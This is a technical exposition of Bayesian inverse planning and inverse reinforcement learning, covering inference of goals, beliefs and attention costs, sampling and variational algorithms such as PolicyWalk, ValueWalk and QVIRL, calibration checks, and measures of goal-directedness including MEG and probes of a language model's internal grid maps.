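Alternatively, the agent may have taken the detour to reach a noodle shop on the longer route, not knowing that it was closed. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, people who were not told whether the agent knew the area explained its path by false beliefs or simple preferences more often than by temptation. The model ranked the explanations similarly.

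Suppose an agent is equally likely to prefer noodles or the café, and equally likely to know or not know that the noodle shop is closed. It heads for the noodle shop with probability 0.9 if it prefers noodles and thinks the shop is open, and with probability 0.1 in the other three cases. After seeing it head there, an observer should be 83% confident that it prefers noodles and 75% confident that it both prefers noodles and falsely believes the shop is open. An observer who assumed that the agent knew the shop was closed would stay at 50%. If the agent then ate at the café, that observer would probably take this as a sign that it preferred the café.

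Over a longer episode, the agent's beliefs change as it sees more. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* gives the joint posterior in the form

P(g, b₀…b_T | actions) ∝ P(g) Σ_states P(s₀) P(b₀ | s₀) Π_t P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) P(bₜ | sₜ),

where bₜ is the agent's belief at time t. The agent chooses each action according to its belief, while the actual state determines what happens next and what the agent then sees. The sum over states is there because the observer may not know the true situation either. An observer who does know it can leave that sum out.

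A full belief about where objects are gives a probability to every possible arrangement, and the number of arrangements grows very quickly with the number of objects. Ten objects that could each be in any of ten rooms have ten billion arrangements. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) instead tracks a separate belief about the location of each object, which takes only 100 numbers in this example. Separate beliefs cannot represent someone who knows that their keys and wallet are together but doesn't know where. *AutoToM* (2025) automates the earlier step of choosing a model. It proposes which mental states to include, such as a goal alone or a goal and a belief, and adjusts the model as it goes along.

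### Agents with noisy senses

An agent may also be wrong about how the world works or how its own body moves. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2019) assumes that an animal acts optimally according to its own internal model, which may not match the real task. In the paper's example, an agent with only a noisy sense of its own motion has to travel to where a virtual firefly briefly flashed. An agent that keeps stopping short may find moving too much effort, or it may think it has travelled further than it has.

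Daptardar and colleagues train a neural network on the whole range of internal models at once, because solving the task again for each one would take too long. They then look for the internal model that makes the observed behaviour most probable. The method recovered the internal models of simulated agents about as precisely as the amount of data allowed. It fills in the agent's most likely observation at each moment rather than summing over everything the agent might have sensed.

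Straub, Schultheis and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control with local linearization for non-linear partially observable systems*, sum over the agent's hidden beliefs. They also allow for an observer who sees a person's arm reach for an object but not the commands to the muscles. The arm's next movement depends on both where the arm is and where the person thinks it is, so the observer keeps a distribution over the person's current belief and updates it after each movement.

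Straub and colleagues make this fast by approximating the movement as linear and the uncertainty as Gaussian around the observed path. They applied the method to balancing tasks, navigation and reaching. The approximation works better for smooth movements than for situations with two very different possibilities, such as when a person thinks a target is either far to the left or far to the right.

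### Costly attention

An agent that can see everything may still attend to only some of it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who picks a few objects to consider, plans as if the others did not exist, and then drives on the real road. Each object considered lowers the driver's utility by one unit, so the driver does better to ignore a parked car that makes no difference to the route.

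Drivers also have habits of attention. For example, someone from southern California may tend to overlook ice. If this bias has a weight of −10, considering a patch of ice is worthwhile only if it improves the plan by about 11 units or more. In one simulated scene, a driver with this bias drives over the first patch of ice but avoids the second. With a weight of −100, the driver goes over both and risks sliding into parked cars.

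The observer infers the bias by summing over the sets of objects that the driver may have considered. Banerjee and colleagues compared this method with inverse reinforcement learning in a scene where a driver who overlooked ice crossed two icy gaps about equally often. Inverse reinforcement learning could add a reward for driving on ice and adjust the softmax noise, the rate of random actions and the discount factor. Its best-fitting driver still mainly used the first gap, drove more erratically, and sometimes failed to reach its destination. In this scene, no reward in the range they tried reproduced the effect of overlooking the ice.

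In tests with 1,000 simulated drivers, estimates of their biases were good for ice and traffic cones but poor for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries a penalty of 100 units, so nearly every driver attends to parked cars, whatever their habits. To learn about a bias, an observer therefore needs scenes in which it affects behaviour. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) addresses how to choose such scenes, and trains a model to predict how informative each one would be.

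Banerjee and colleagues also recovered attention biases in ten scenes from a large set of real traffic recordings. Each estimate used 80 simulated drives, or about 12 minutes of driving. To keep the problem manageable, they assumed that the driver considered only one other vehicle. With 15 vehicles, that gives 15 possibilities, rather than the 32,768 there would be if the driver could consider any combination. The other vehicles followed the recordings, but the drivers being studied were simulated. These drivers never shifted their attention during a drive, and their reward function was known. The method has not yet been shown to infer a real driver's goals and attention together.

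Economists study a related model called rational inattention, in which an agent decides how much information to gather before it acts. Krishnamurthy presents a test for whether an agent's choices fit this model. To apply the test, the observer has to know the true state each time and watch the agent in at least two settings with different rewards.

For example, an inspector looks for faults in parts, half of which are faulty. A correct verdict earns $1 on ordinary days and $10 on audit days. The inspector is right 60% of the time on ordinary days and 80% on audit days. The extra accuracy is worth $2 per part on audit days, so the extra effort must cost the inspector at most $2 per part. On ordinary days the extra accuracy would be worth only $0.20 per part, and the inspector does not make the effort, so it must cost at least $0.20. If the inspector were instead right 80% of the time on ordinary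 days and 60% on audit days, no cost of attention could explain the behaviour.

The full test checks that no other action would do better given what the agent seems to know, and that the agent could not gain by swapping its levels of attention between settings. In Krishnamurthy's version the rewards are unknown too, so the observer gets a range of rewards and attention costs that fit the behaviour equally well. The test also assumes enough observations to know exactly how often the agent takes each action in each state, which is realistic for a repeated laboratory task but not for a single trajectory.

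The cost of attention also matters when a person responds to suggestions. A programmer may reject a large rewrite of some code because it is worse, or because it would take too long to check. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model the probability of acceptance as

P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV − ρ g(d)]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), ΔV is the improvement in the user's eyes, d is the size of the change, g(d) is how hard a change of that size is to check, ρ is how much this difficulty puts the user off, and κ is how consistently the user responds. Suppose κ = 1 and the user rejects a change with g(d) = 4. A user who sees no improvement but checks changes easily (ΔV = 0, ρ = 0) would reject it half the time. One who sees an improvement of 2 but finds checking costly (ΔV = 2, ρ = 1) would reject it 88% of the time. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the rejection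 raises the probability of the second user to 64%, so it is evidence that the user values the change. Zhu and colleagues have tested the model only with simulated users on small graphs.

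## Computing the posterior

On the small grid, the observer could calculate the Q-values from the distances. In most environments, the observer has to solve a separate planning problem for each candidate utility function to find them.

The posterior can be computed exactly when the list of candidates is short. An 8×8 grid has 64 squares, so solving 64 planning problems covers every possible destination. Three feature weights with 20 possible values each give 8,000 candidates, which a computer can still solve on a small grid. But if every square has its own reward, with only ten possible levels, there are 10⁶⁴ reward functions. Solving for even one candidate can also take a long time. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that training a neural network to estimate Q-values can take hours, and that the older methods would have to repeat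 this thousands of times.

Even with a short list of goals, the sum over other unknowns can be long. SIPS handled the agent's possible plans by keeping a limited number of weighted hypotheses. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) consider an observer who sees a single snapshot of an agent and has to sum over the paths it might have taken to get there. An earlier method simulated whole journeys and discarded those that missed the observed square. It took over 300,000 simulations per goal on a 7×7 grid. Chandra and colleagues trace paths backwards and forwards from the observed square, so every path passes through it, and get comparable results with ten samples per goal. In some of their tests they also plan backwards from each goal, which lets them reuse most of the search across paths.

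### A random walk over reward functions

When there are too many candidates to list, the observer can draw a sample of reward functions from the posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) does this with a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability. In PolicyWalk, the version by Ramachandran and Amir, each point of the walk is a list of rewards, one for each state:

1. Pick a list of rewards at random and find the optimal policy for it.
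2. Propose a neighbouring list, a small fixed distance away.
3. Calculate the Q-values of the current policy under the proposed rewards. This is cheap, because the value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards.
4. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the one the policy chooses, update the policy. The new optimal policy usually differs only slightly from the old one, so a few steps of improvement are enough.
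5. Move to the proposed list with probability min(1, P_new/P_old), where the two P's are prior times likelihood. Otherwise stay put. Then return to step 2.

Suppose one reward function is twice as probable as its neighbour. The walk always accepts a proposed move to the more probable one, but accepts a proposed move back half the time. If these were the only two candidates, the walk would spend two thirds of its time at the more probable one. The observer never needs to add up the probabilities of all reward functions, because the walk uses only the ratio of two probabilities, and the total cancels in that ratio.

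The normaliser inside the likelihood does not cancel, and leaving it out distorts the posterior, as it did on the small grid. In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey (2023) compared methods on three simulated robot tasks and found that leaving out the normaliser gave the least accurate rewards in all three. The most accurate method was Double MH, a form of MCMC that simulates extra demonstrations so that the normalisers cancel. It also did best when ten people taught a real robot arm by correcting its movements.

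### How long the walk has to be

Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk gets close to the posterior in a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the number of states, N. The theorem requires a uniform prior between −R_max and R_max, with R_max shrinking in proportion to 1/N. The logarithm of the posterior then stays close to a function with a single peak, so no deep valley can trap the walk.

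The guarantee is weaker than it looks. The bound on the number of steps contains a factor e^(2b), where b = 2αN·R_max/(1 − γ). With 100 states, α = 1, γ = 0.9 and R_max = 0.01, b is 20 and the factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷. Ramachandran and Amir argue that requiring small rewards is no real restriction, because rescaling all the rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But rescaling changes the behaviour of a softmax agent. With these numbers, the best action in a state is at most 1.22 times as probable as the worst. To describe an agent that picks the best action more reliably, the observer has to raise α, which also raises b. The proof also leaves out the normaliser.

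PolicyWalk can still work well on small problems. Ramachandran and Amir compared its samples for a 16-state MDP with the simulated rewards that had produced the same trajectory, and the two sets looked very similar.

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) avoids planning by using people's judgements about which of two trajectories is better. The likelihood depends only on the total features of each trajectory, which the program calculates once and stores. This makes it practical to run 200,000 steps of MCMC on Atari video games. However, someone has to supply the comparisons, so the method doesn't work for an observer who can only watch the agent.

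### The most probable reward function

An observer could save effort by looking only for the reward function with the highest posterior density, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. This can mislead when the posterior has several peaks, because the highest peak may be narrow and contain little of the probability. Suppose a reward has an 80% chance of lying between 0 and 0.8 and a 20% chance of lying between 0.90 and 0.92, with the probability spread evenly within each range. The density is 1 in the wide range and 10 in the narrow one. The MAP estimate therefore lies between 0.90 and 0.92, although the reward is probably below 0.8.

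For this reason, Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean of the posterior. They also prove that the best policy for the mean reward loses the least value on average, provided the environment stays the same. But the mean can be a poor description of the agent. In the bus stop example, the commuter may like the stop or one of the two buses. Averaging these three explanations gives a commuter who likes the stop and both buses equally, which matches none of them.

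In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim defend the MAP estimate with an example that has five states in a chain. One action usually moves the agent to the right and the other sends it back to the first state. The true rewards are 0.1 in the first state, 1 in the last and 0 in between, so the agent should always try to move right. The observer sees it do so in every state and has to infer the first and last rewards, which must lie between 0 and 1. Averaging over this range pulls both estimates towards the middle. The MAP estimate gives the right policy, but under the posterior mean the best policy for an agent in the first state is to stay there, contrary to what the observer saw.

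Choi and Kim also compared the two on larger grids, using the true prior and the same likelihood. The policy from the MAP estimate lost less value in all four cases where they had results for both. In one case the losses were 0.16 and 2.21, and the gaps were smaller in the other three. But their search climbs from a starting point to the nearest peak, so it may miss the highest one.

Both sides of this dispute reduce the posterior to one reward function. An observer who wants to predict the agent's actions can instead keep all the samples, calculate the action probabilities under each, and average them. In the chain, reward functions that favour moving right then affect the prediction in proportion to their probability, whatever the average reward is.

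### Starting from Q-values

Going from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but going the other way takes only a subtraction. Rearranging the Bellman equation, which links the value of an action to the value of what follows, gives

R(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q\*(s′, a′).

The walker three steps from a door had Q-values of −3 for a step towards it, −4 for standing still and −5 for a step away. The best Q-values in the resulting states are −2, −3 and −4. With no discounting, subtracting these from the first three gives a reward of −1 for each action, which is the penalty per turn.

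*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) uses this in a method called ValueWalk, which proposes Q-values instead of rewards. The softmax rule turns the Q-values directly into a likelihood, and the subtraction gives the rewards needed for the prior. Because the prior is a density over rewards and the walk moves through Q-values, the calculation also needs a conversion factor. This factor changes only when the best action in some state changes, and leaving it out made little difference in practice.

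Every step of the calculation is differentiable, so ValueWalk can compute the gradient, the direction in which the posterior increases fastest. This lets it use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which uses the gradient to make long moves that still end at probable values. The table shows the seconds needed per effective sample on grids of three sizes. Because successive points of a random walk are similar, an effective sample is the number of steps that provides as much information as one independent draw.

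| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, PolicyWalk would take nearly three days to produce 1,000 effective samples, while ValueWalk would take 13 minutes. Bajgar and colleagues compared the samples themselves on the smallest grid and found that the two methods gave matching posteriors.

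Those samples also preserve correlations between the rewards of different squares. The agent on the nine-state grid always walked to a corner that ended the episode. The corner's true reward was 10, but some samples gave it a slightly negative reward. In those samples the other squares had negative rewards too, so the agent might have gone to the corner just to avoid collecting more negative rewards. An observer who looked at each square's reward separately would miss this explanation.

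ValueWalk also works with continuous states, but slowly. It took between 2 and 19 hours on three standard control tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft.

### AVRIL and its narrow posteriors

Variational inference is faster because it replaces sampling with optimisation. The observer chooses a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and adjusts the parameters to find the member closest to the posterior. Chan and van der Schaar's AVRIL applies this to rewards. One neural network gives a mean and variance for the reward in each state, and another gives a single estimate of each Q-value. A penalty of strength λ keeps the two consistent.

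AVRIL took one to five minutes on the tasks that took ValueWalk hours. Chan and van der Schaar also used it in medicine, where experimenting on patients to learn more would be unethical. It inferred from hospital records of doctors' decisions in intensive care that putting a patient on a ventilator becomes much more rewarding when blood oxygen falls below average.

However, relying on a single estimate of the Q-values is a serious weakness, because many sets of Q-values may fit the behaviour and a posterior tied to one of them is too narrow. The width also depends heavily on λ. In Bajgar and colleagues' test on a nine-state grid, five of the rewards had standard deviations below 0.2 with λ = 0.2, when they should have been between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.5 nearly all the uncertainty disappeared, and with λ = 0.1 the posterior was almost the same as the prior. *Toward Information Theoretic Active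 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that a variational method's uncertainty estimates were too unreliable to use, and relies on PolicyWalk and ValueWalk instead.

### Q-based Variational IRL

In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues published Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), which combines variational inference with a full distribution over Q-values.

**Modelling the Q-values.** A neural network takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and standard deviation for the Q-value, along with a short vector describing the pair. Pairs with similar vectors have strongly correlated Q-values. The means, standard deviations and correlations define a joint Gaussian distribution over the Q-values.

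The correlations matter because a reward is a difference between Q-values. Suppose the Q-value of an action and the value of the next state each have a standard deviation of 10, and γ = 0.9. The reward then has a standard deviation of about 13.5 if the two are independent, but only about 3.2 if their correlation is 0.95. The observer may therefore know the reward for a single step fairly well while being very unsure of the agent's long-run return.

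**Approximating the maximum.** QVIRL recovers a reward by subtracting the value of the best next action. That value is the maximum of several Gaussian variables, which is not itself Gaussian, so QVIRL approximates it with a method Charles Clark published in 1961. The method replaces the maximum of two variables with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, then does the same with that Gaussian and the third variable, and so on. The recovered rewards are then Gaussian too.

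A simpler approximation is to use only the action with the highest mean Q-value. If two actions have independent Q-values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the larger of the two has a mean of 0.56, while this shortcut gives 0. With γ = 0.9, the observer would then overestimate the previous step's reward by about 0.5. When one action is clearly better, the two approximations agree. Bajgar and colleagues found that the shortcut usually works well, and they recommend it as a starting point for new implementations.

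**Calculating the likelihood.** The probability of an action is now an average of the softmax rule over all the Q-values the agent might have. There is no exact formula for this average, so QVIRL uses

P(a | s) ≈ 1 / Σ_a′ exp(−β(μ_a − μ_a′) / √(1 + 3β²v_aa′/π²)),

where μ_a is the mean Q-value of action a and v_aa′ is the variance of the difference between two Q-values. The more uncertain the difference, the closer the probabilities are to equal. For example, one of two actions has a mean 2 higher than the other, and β = 1. If the observer knows the Q-values exactly, the agent chooses the better action with probability 0.88. If each has a standard deviation of 2 and they are independent, the probability falls to 0.75. With a correlation of 0.9 it is 0.86, because the two values then tend to rise and fall together.

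**Training the network.** The program adjusts the network to minimise

−Σ log P(a | s) + KL(posterior over rewards ‖ prior over rewards).

The sum runs over the observed actions and is small when the model predicts them well. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, so the second term penalises rewards that the behaviour gives no reason to infer. On a small grid, the program can calculate this term over every state and action. In continuous environments, it has to use a sample of states, including some the expert did not visit, and the user has to choose how much weight to give the term.

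### Calibration and Atari results

Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on 100 random 8×8 grids. On each grid, a simulated expert with β = 2 gave five demonstrations of five steps each, so it visited at most 25 of the 64 squares. They used 5,000 samples from ValueWalk as a reference for the true posterior.

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
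| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Distance from ValueWalk's posterior over rewards | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's action probabilities | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Score of a policy based on the mean reward | 75 | 71 | −22 |

In the last row, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100. AVRIL did badly even though Bajgar and colleagues had tuned λ for it on separate grids.

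The 90% figure is necessary for a good posterior but not sufficient. The true rewards came from the same distribution as the prior, so an observer who ignored the demonstrations and reported the prior would also have been right 90% of the time. The distances from the reference are more informative. QVIRL's posterior over rewards was much closer to the reference than AVRIL's, but QVIRL's predictions of the agent's actions were only slightly closer.

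Bajgar and colleagues also trained QVIRL on two Atari games directly from the screen images, which they say no earlier Bayesian method had done. They compared it with methods including behavioural cloning, which copies an expert's actions without inferring rewards, and IQ-Learn, which learns a single estimate of the Q-values. Each method learned from 20 games played by an expert.

| | Behavioural cloning | IQ-Learn | AVRIL | QVIRL |
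|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong score | 19.1 | 20.0 | −5.2 | 19.7 |
| Space Invaders score | 597 | 740 | 658 | 701 |
| Log-likelihood of new expert actions, Pong | −14.8 | −12.4 | −8.8 | −2.1 |
| Log-likelihood of new expert actions, Space Invaders | −18.7 | −9.0 | −18.6 | −5.2 |

QVIRL played about as well as IQ-Learn and predicted the expert's actions much better than any of the others. However, both games have six possible actions, and guessing at random would give an average log-likelihood of −1.8 per action. If the figures in the table are averages of this kind, all four methods were too confident in their predictions. These games also had no reference posterior, so the good calibration on the grids may not carry over.

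### Checking the result

An observer can test the computation on simulated agents whose utilities are known. Testing on one agent is not enough, because a correct program can seem to fail. On the small grid, for example, an agent that wanted A went east, east and north, and the correct posterior gave A only 36%.

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, recommend repeating the test many times. Each time, the observer draws a utility function from the prior, simulates an agent that has it, computes the posterior from the agent's behaviour, and draws perhaps 99 samples from it. The observer counts how many of the sampled values of some reward fall below the true one. If the computation is right, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely. Too many counts near 0 and 99 mean the posterior is too narrow, and too many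 in the middle mean it is too wide. Successive samples from a random walk resemble one another, which also pushes the counts towards the ends, so the observer should thin them first.

Checking interval coverage is a simpler version of this test. With 100 simulated agents and one reward checked for each, correct 90% intervals will usually contain the true value in 84 to 96 cases.

These tests cannot show whether the decision model is right, because the simulated agents follow it by construction. To test the model, the observer can hide some of the real agent's actions and see how well the posterior predicts them. When Bajgar and colleagues did this on the spacecraft task, AVRIL's average log-likelihood after one demonstration was about −10, equivalent to giving the expert's action a probability of 0.00005 out of four possible actions. ValueWalk's predictions improved steadily with more demonstrations.

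Held-out actions can also help the observer choose β. In grid tests where QVIRL assumed the wrong β, Bajgar and colleagues found it better to underestimate the expert's reliability slightly than to overestimate it.

Finally, the observer should run the computation from several starting points, since a random walk can stay near one peak for a long time. A common measure, R̂, compares the variation between walks with the variation within each one, and is close to 1 when the walks agree. ValueWalk's R̂ was at most 1.01 for every reward on the nine-state grid. But walks can agree because they have all missed the same peak. In the bus stop example, the observer should therefore start one walk from the utilities of a commuter who likes the stop and one from those of a commuter who likes each bus.

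## Testing whether a goal explanation is warranted

The methods so far assume that the observed system has goals. Bayes' rule gives one candidate goal the highest probability even when this assumption is false. For example, an observer watching a falling stone might consider the ground, a treetop and a cloud as its possible goals. The posterior probability that the stone's goal is the ground soon comes close to 1.

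Adding a random mover to the list of possible explanations doesn't help much with a stone, which follows a simple law rather than moving at random. The observer therefore has to compare goal explanations with explanations based on simple laws.

*Agents and Devices* describes a test for whether a goal explanation is warranted, based on Dennett's physical and intentional stances. It calls a system a device if the observer describes it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by the utility function it optimises. A thrown stone is a device, because Newton's laws predict its parabola directly and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain that path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board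 game Go, is easier to describe as an agent. It plays well without searching ahead, so it is purely reactive, but writing it out as a rule would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

### Rules against goals

Write x for the system's inputs and y for its outputs. The observer averages the probability of the outputs over all the rules it considers, and separately over all the goals:

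P(y | x, device) = Σ_d w_d P(y | x, d)

P(y | x, agent) = Σ_u w_u P(y | x, u)

The weights w_d and w_u are priors, and each set adds up to one. If devices and agents are equally likely beforehand, then

P(agent | x, y) = P(y | x, agent) / [P(y | x, agent) + P(y | x, device)].

The experiments use a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The four goals are to reach each balloon, with equal weights, and the agent makes ε-greedy errors with ε integrated out as before. A rule chooses the next move from just two facts: what is in the cell directly ahead, and what the last move was. There are 24 such situations and four moves, which gives about 10¹⁴ rules without errors. The rules can also make errors, and the observer starts with a uniform prior over the probabilities of the four moves in each situation. If the system has taken the moves n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times in some situation, n times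 in all, that situation contributes a factor of

3! n₁! n₂! n₃! n₄! / (n + 3)!

to the probability under the device explanation.

Suppose the system is already moving east along an empty corridor and takes ten more steps east. The situation is the same each time, so the device explanation gives these steps a probability of 3! 10! / 13!, or 1/286. If one of the four balloons lies straight ahead and the others lie behind, the agent explanation gives them a probability of 1/4 × 1/11, or 1/44. The agent explanation is 6.5 times as probable, so the system has an 87% chance of being an agent.

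The table gives the experimental results as negative log likelihoods, −ln P. Lower is better, and an explanation that scores 2.3 lower than another makes the behaviour ten times as probable.

| Behaviour | Rule | Goal | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Rule |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Goal |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Goal |
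| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 | Rule |
| Changing target midway, goal switching allowed | 64.5 | 30.3 | Goal |
| Changing target midway, goal switching not allowed | 64.5 | 92.1 | Rule |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Rule |

Going straight to a balloon favours a goal explanation by about 940 to 1. The 30-step detour still favours one, because that balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule would be unlikely to get there at all.

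The two-way test gives a 92% probability that the random mover is a device. But choosing each move with probability 1/4 gives a score of 100 ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than the score of either explanation. If the observer adds pure chance as a third explanation and gives all three equal prior probability, pure chance gets a posterior probability of 95%. The two-way test therefore has a milder version of the problem it was meant to solve, since it also favours one explanation when both are poor.

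### How the observer's priors affect the answer

Whether the system that changed its target counts as an agent or a device depends on whether the observer's prior allows goals to change. The number of candidate goals matters too. In the corridor, if the observer considers 100 goals and only one of them lies ahead, the figure for the goal explanation falls from 1/44 to 1/1100. The same ten steps then favour a rule by nearly 4 to 1.

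The wall-following system might look like an agent to an observer who included "avoid walls" among the goals. Likewise, a richer set of rules makes devices more plausible. The rules in the experiments cover only the cell ahead, so they can't express "go to the blue balloon". If the observer allows any computer program as a rule, with a prior of 2^(−L) for a program of L bits, some programs will contain a planner and a goal. If the planner takes 10 extra bits to write, the evidence can never favour an agent over a device by more than about 1,000 to 1, however long the observer watches.

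A prior that also penalises slow programs weakens this limit, because planning takes time. But the agent explanation isn't penalised for the time its planning takes, so almost everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, *Agents and Devices* suggests doubling the penalty on the length L of a goal's description, from 2^(−L) to 2^(−2L).

The resulting probability is therefore subjective. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and argues that whether something is an agent depends on arbitrary choices, such as where to draw the boundary between the system and its environment. For example, a thermostat and the person who sets it could count as one system or two.

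*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes testing whether a system's internal states can be read as beliefs about things it cannot observe, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs and some goal. This test doesn't involve comparing predictions. To apply it, the observer has to know how the internal states change, which behaviour alone doesn't reveal.

### Comparing the best goal with chance

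*Measuring Goal-Directedness* replaces the yes-or-no question with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The score is how much better a utility function predicts the system's actions than random guessing does. For a known utility function U,

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π Σ_t [ln π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − ln(1/m)].

Here π is the system's actual policy, m is the number of available actions, and π_β, a softmax model with rationality parameter β, is the maximum causal entropy policy for U. The formula uses the β that best predicts the system's behaviour, so rescaling the rewards doesn't change the score.

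Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. It can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting β is ln 2, or 0.69, because the model then also predicts an 80% chance of going to the cheese. Its average log probability is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50,

compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that picks at random scores 0. The score measures evidence, so it adds up over decisions. If the mouse gets the cheese in eight runs out of ten, the record is 6.9 times as probable under the 80% model as under chance.

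A mouse that moves away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MEG therefore measures whether the cheese helps predict the mouse's movements, but doesn't show whether the mouse wants or avoids it.

When the utility function is unknown, the observer takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* tests this on a 4×10 grid with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. The class is every utility function that a small neural network can represent.

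With a goal one square long, the optimal policy scored 37.8 against the true reward. Longer goal regions lowered this score, to 18.9 at a length of four, because more policies do well when the goal is easy to reach. When the utility function was unknown, the score stayed between 32 and 35. The optimal policy headed for the nearest part of the goal region, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted the policy better than the true reward did. The search for a utility function can get stuck, so the score it finds is only a lower bound. For the shortest goal it found 34.3, below the true reward's 37.8.

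The gap was wider for agents that made random errors. At an error rate of ε = 0.1, the true reward scored only 2.4, while the best utility function found by the search scored 26.1. This is probably because softmax makes serious mistakes very improbable, so a few random steps towards the cliff force β down. A high MEG for some utility function is therefore weak evidence that the agent is pursuing it.

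### What the score leaves open

MEG uses the best-fitting utility function in the class without penalising complexity, so a class that is too flexible will fit any behaviour. If utility can depend directly on the actions, every error-free policy gets the maximum score, since some utility function rewards exactly what it does. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore tell an observer little. MEG also compares goal explanations only with chance, so a system running in circles will score above zero if some utility function rewards the squares on its route, even though a rule describes its behaviour better.

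An agent's means can look like its goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that if an agent can affect a target only through some intermediate variable, its goal-directedness score is at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. For example, someone saving for a holiday will seem at least as interested in their bank balance as in the holiday, if saving affects the holiday only through the balance. But an observer can find evidence of a distant goal before the plan is complete.

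The observer has to be able to run other policies in the environment, so recordings of the agent are not enough. The calculation may also be infeasible in large environments. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference takes them to different places.

The score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* measures evidence for a goal, so a score of zero does not mean that the agent has no goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, that a mouse in a maze without cheese scores zero whether or not it wants cheese. This is not a problem for the measure, because the mouse's behaviour in that maze provides no evidence that it wants cheese.

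Rajcic and Søgaard's other objections are harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and the observer has to choose how specifically to define its goal. A mouse that wants cheese may also walk away from it, either to bluff a second mouse or because it has a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. Observers who define goals differently can still compare how well the goals they propose predict new behaviour, but several may predict it equally well.

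An agent may also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines goal-directedness as an agent's willingness to use its capabilities. Suppose a language model can compare any two prices correctly, but checks only three of ten shops when asked to find the cheapest item. Its result is poor because it didn't use an ability it has. By this measure, most of the models tested were not fully goal-directed.

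### Sensible actions on a wrong map

False beliefs are another possible cause of failure. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well behaviour alone can predict what an agent guided by a model of the world will do in a new environment. If the agent is a language model, researchers can also examine its internal workings.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the model GPT-OSS-20B text maps of grids and asked it to move to a goal square. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open ground to mazes. The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

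They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to reconstruct the model's map of the grid. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly, and on average it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 58% were optimal on the reconstructed map. An observer who judged the model only by the real grid would count these moves as evidence that it was not pursuing the goal.

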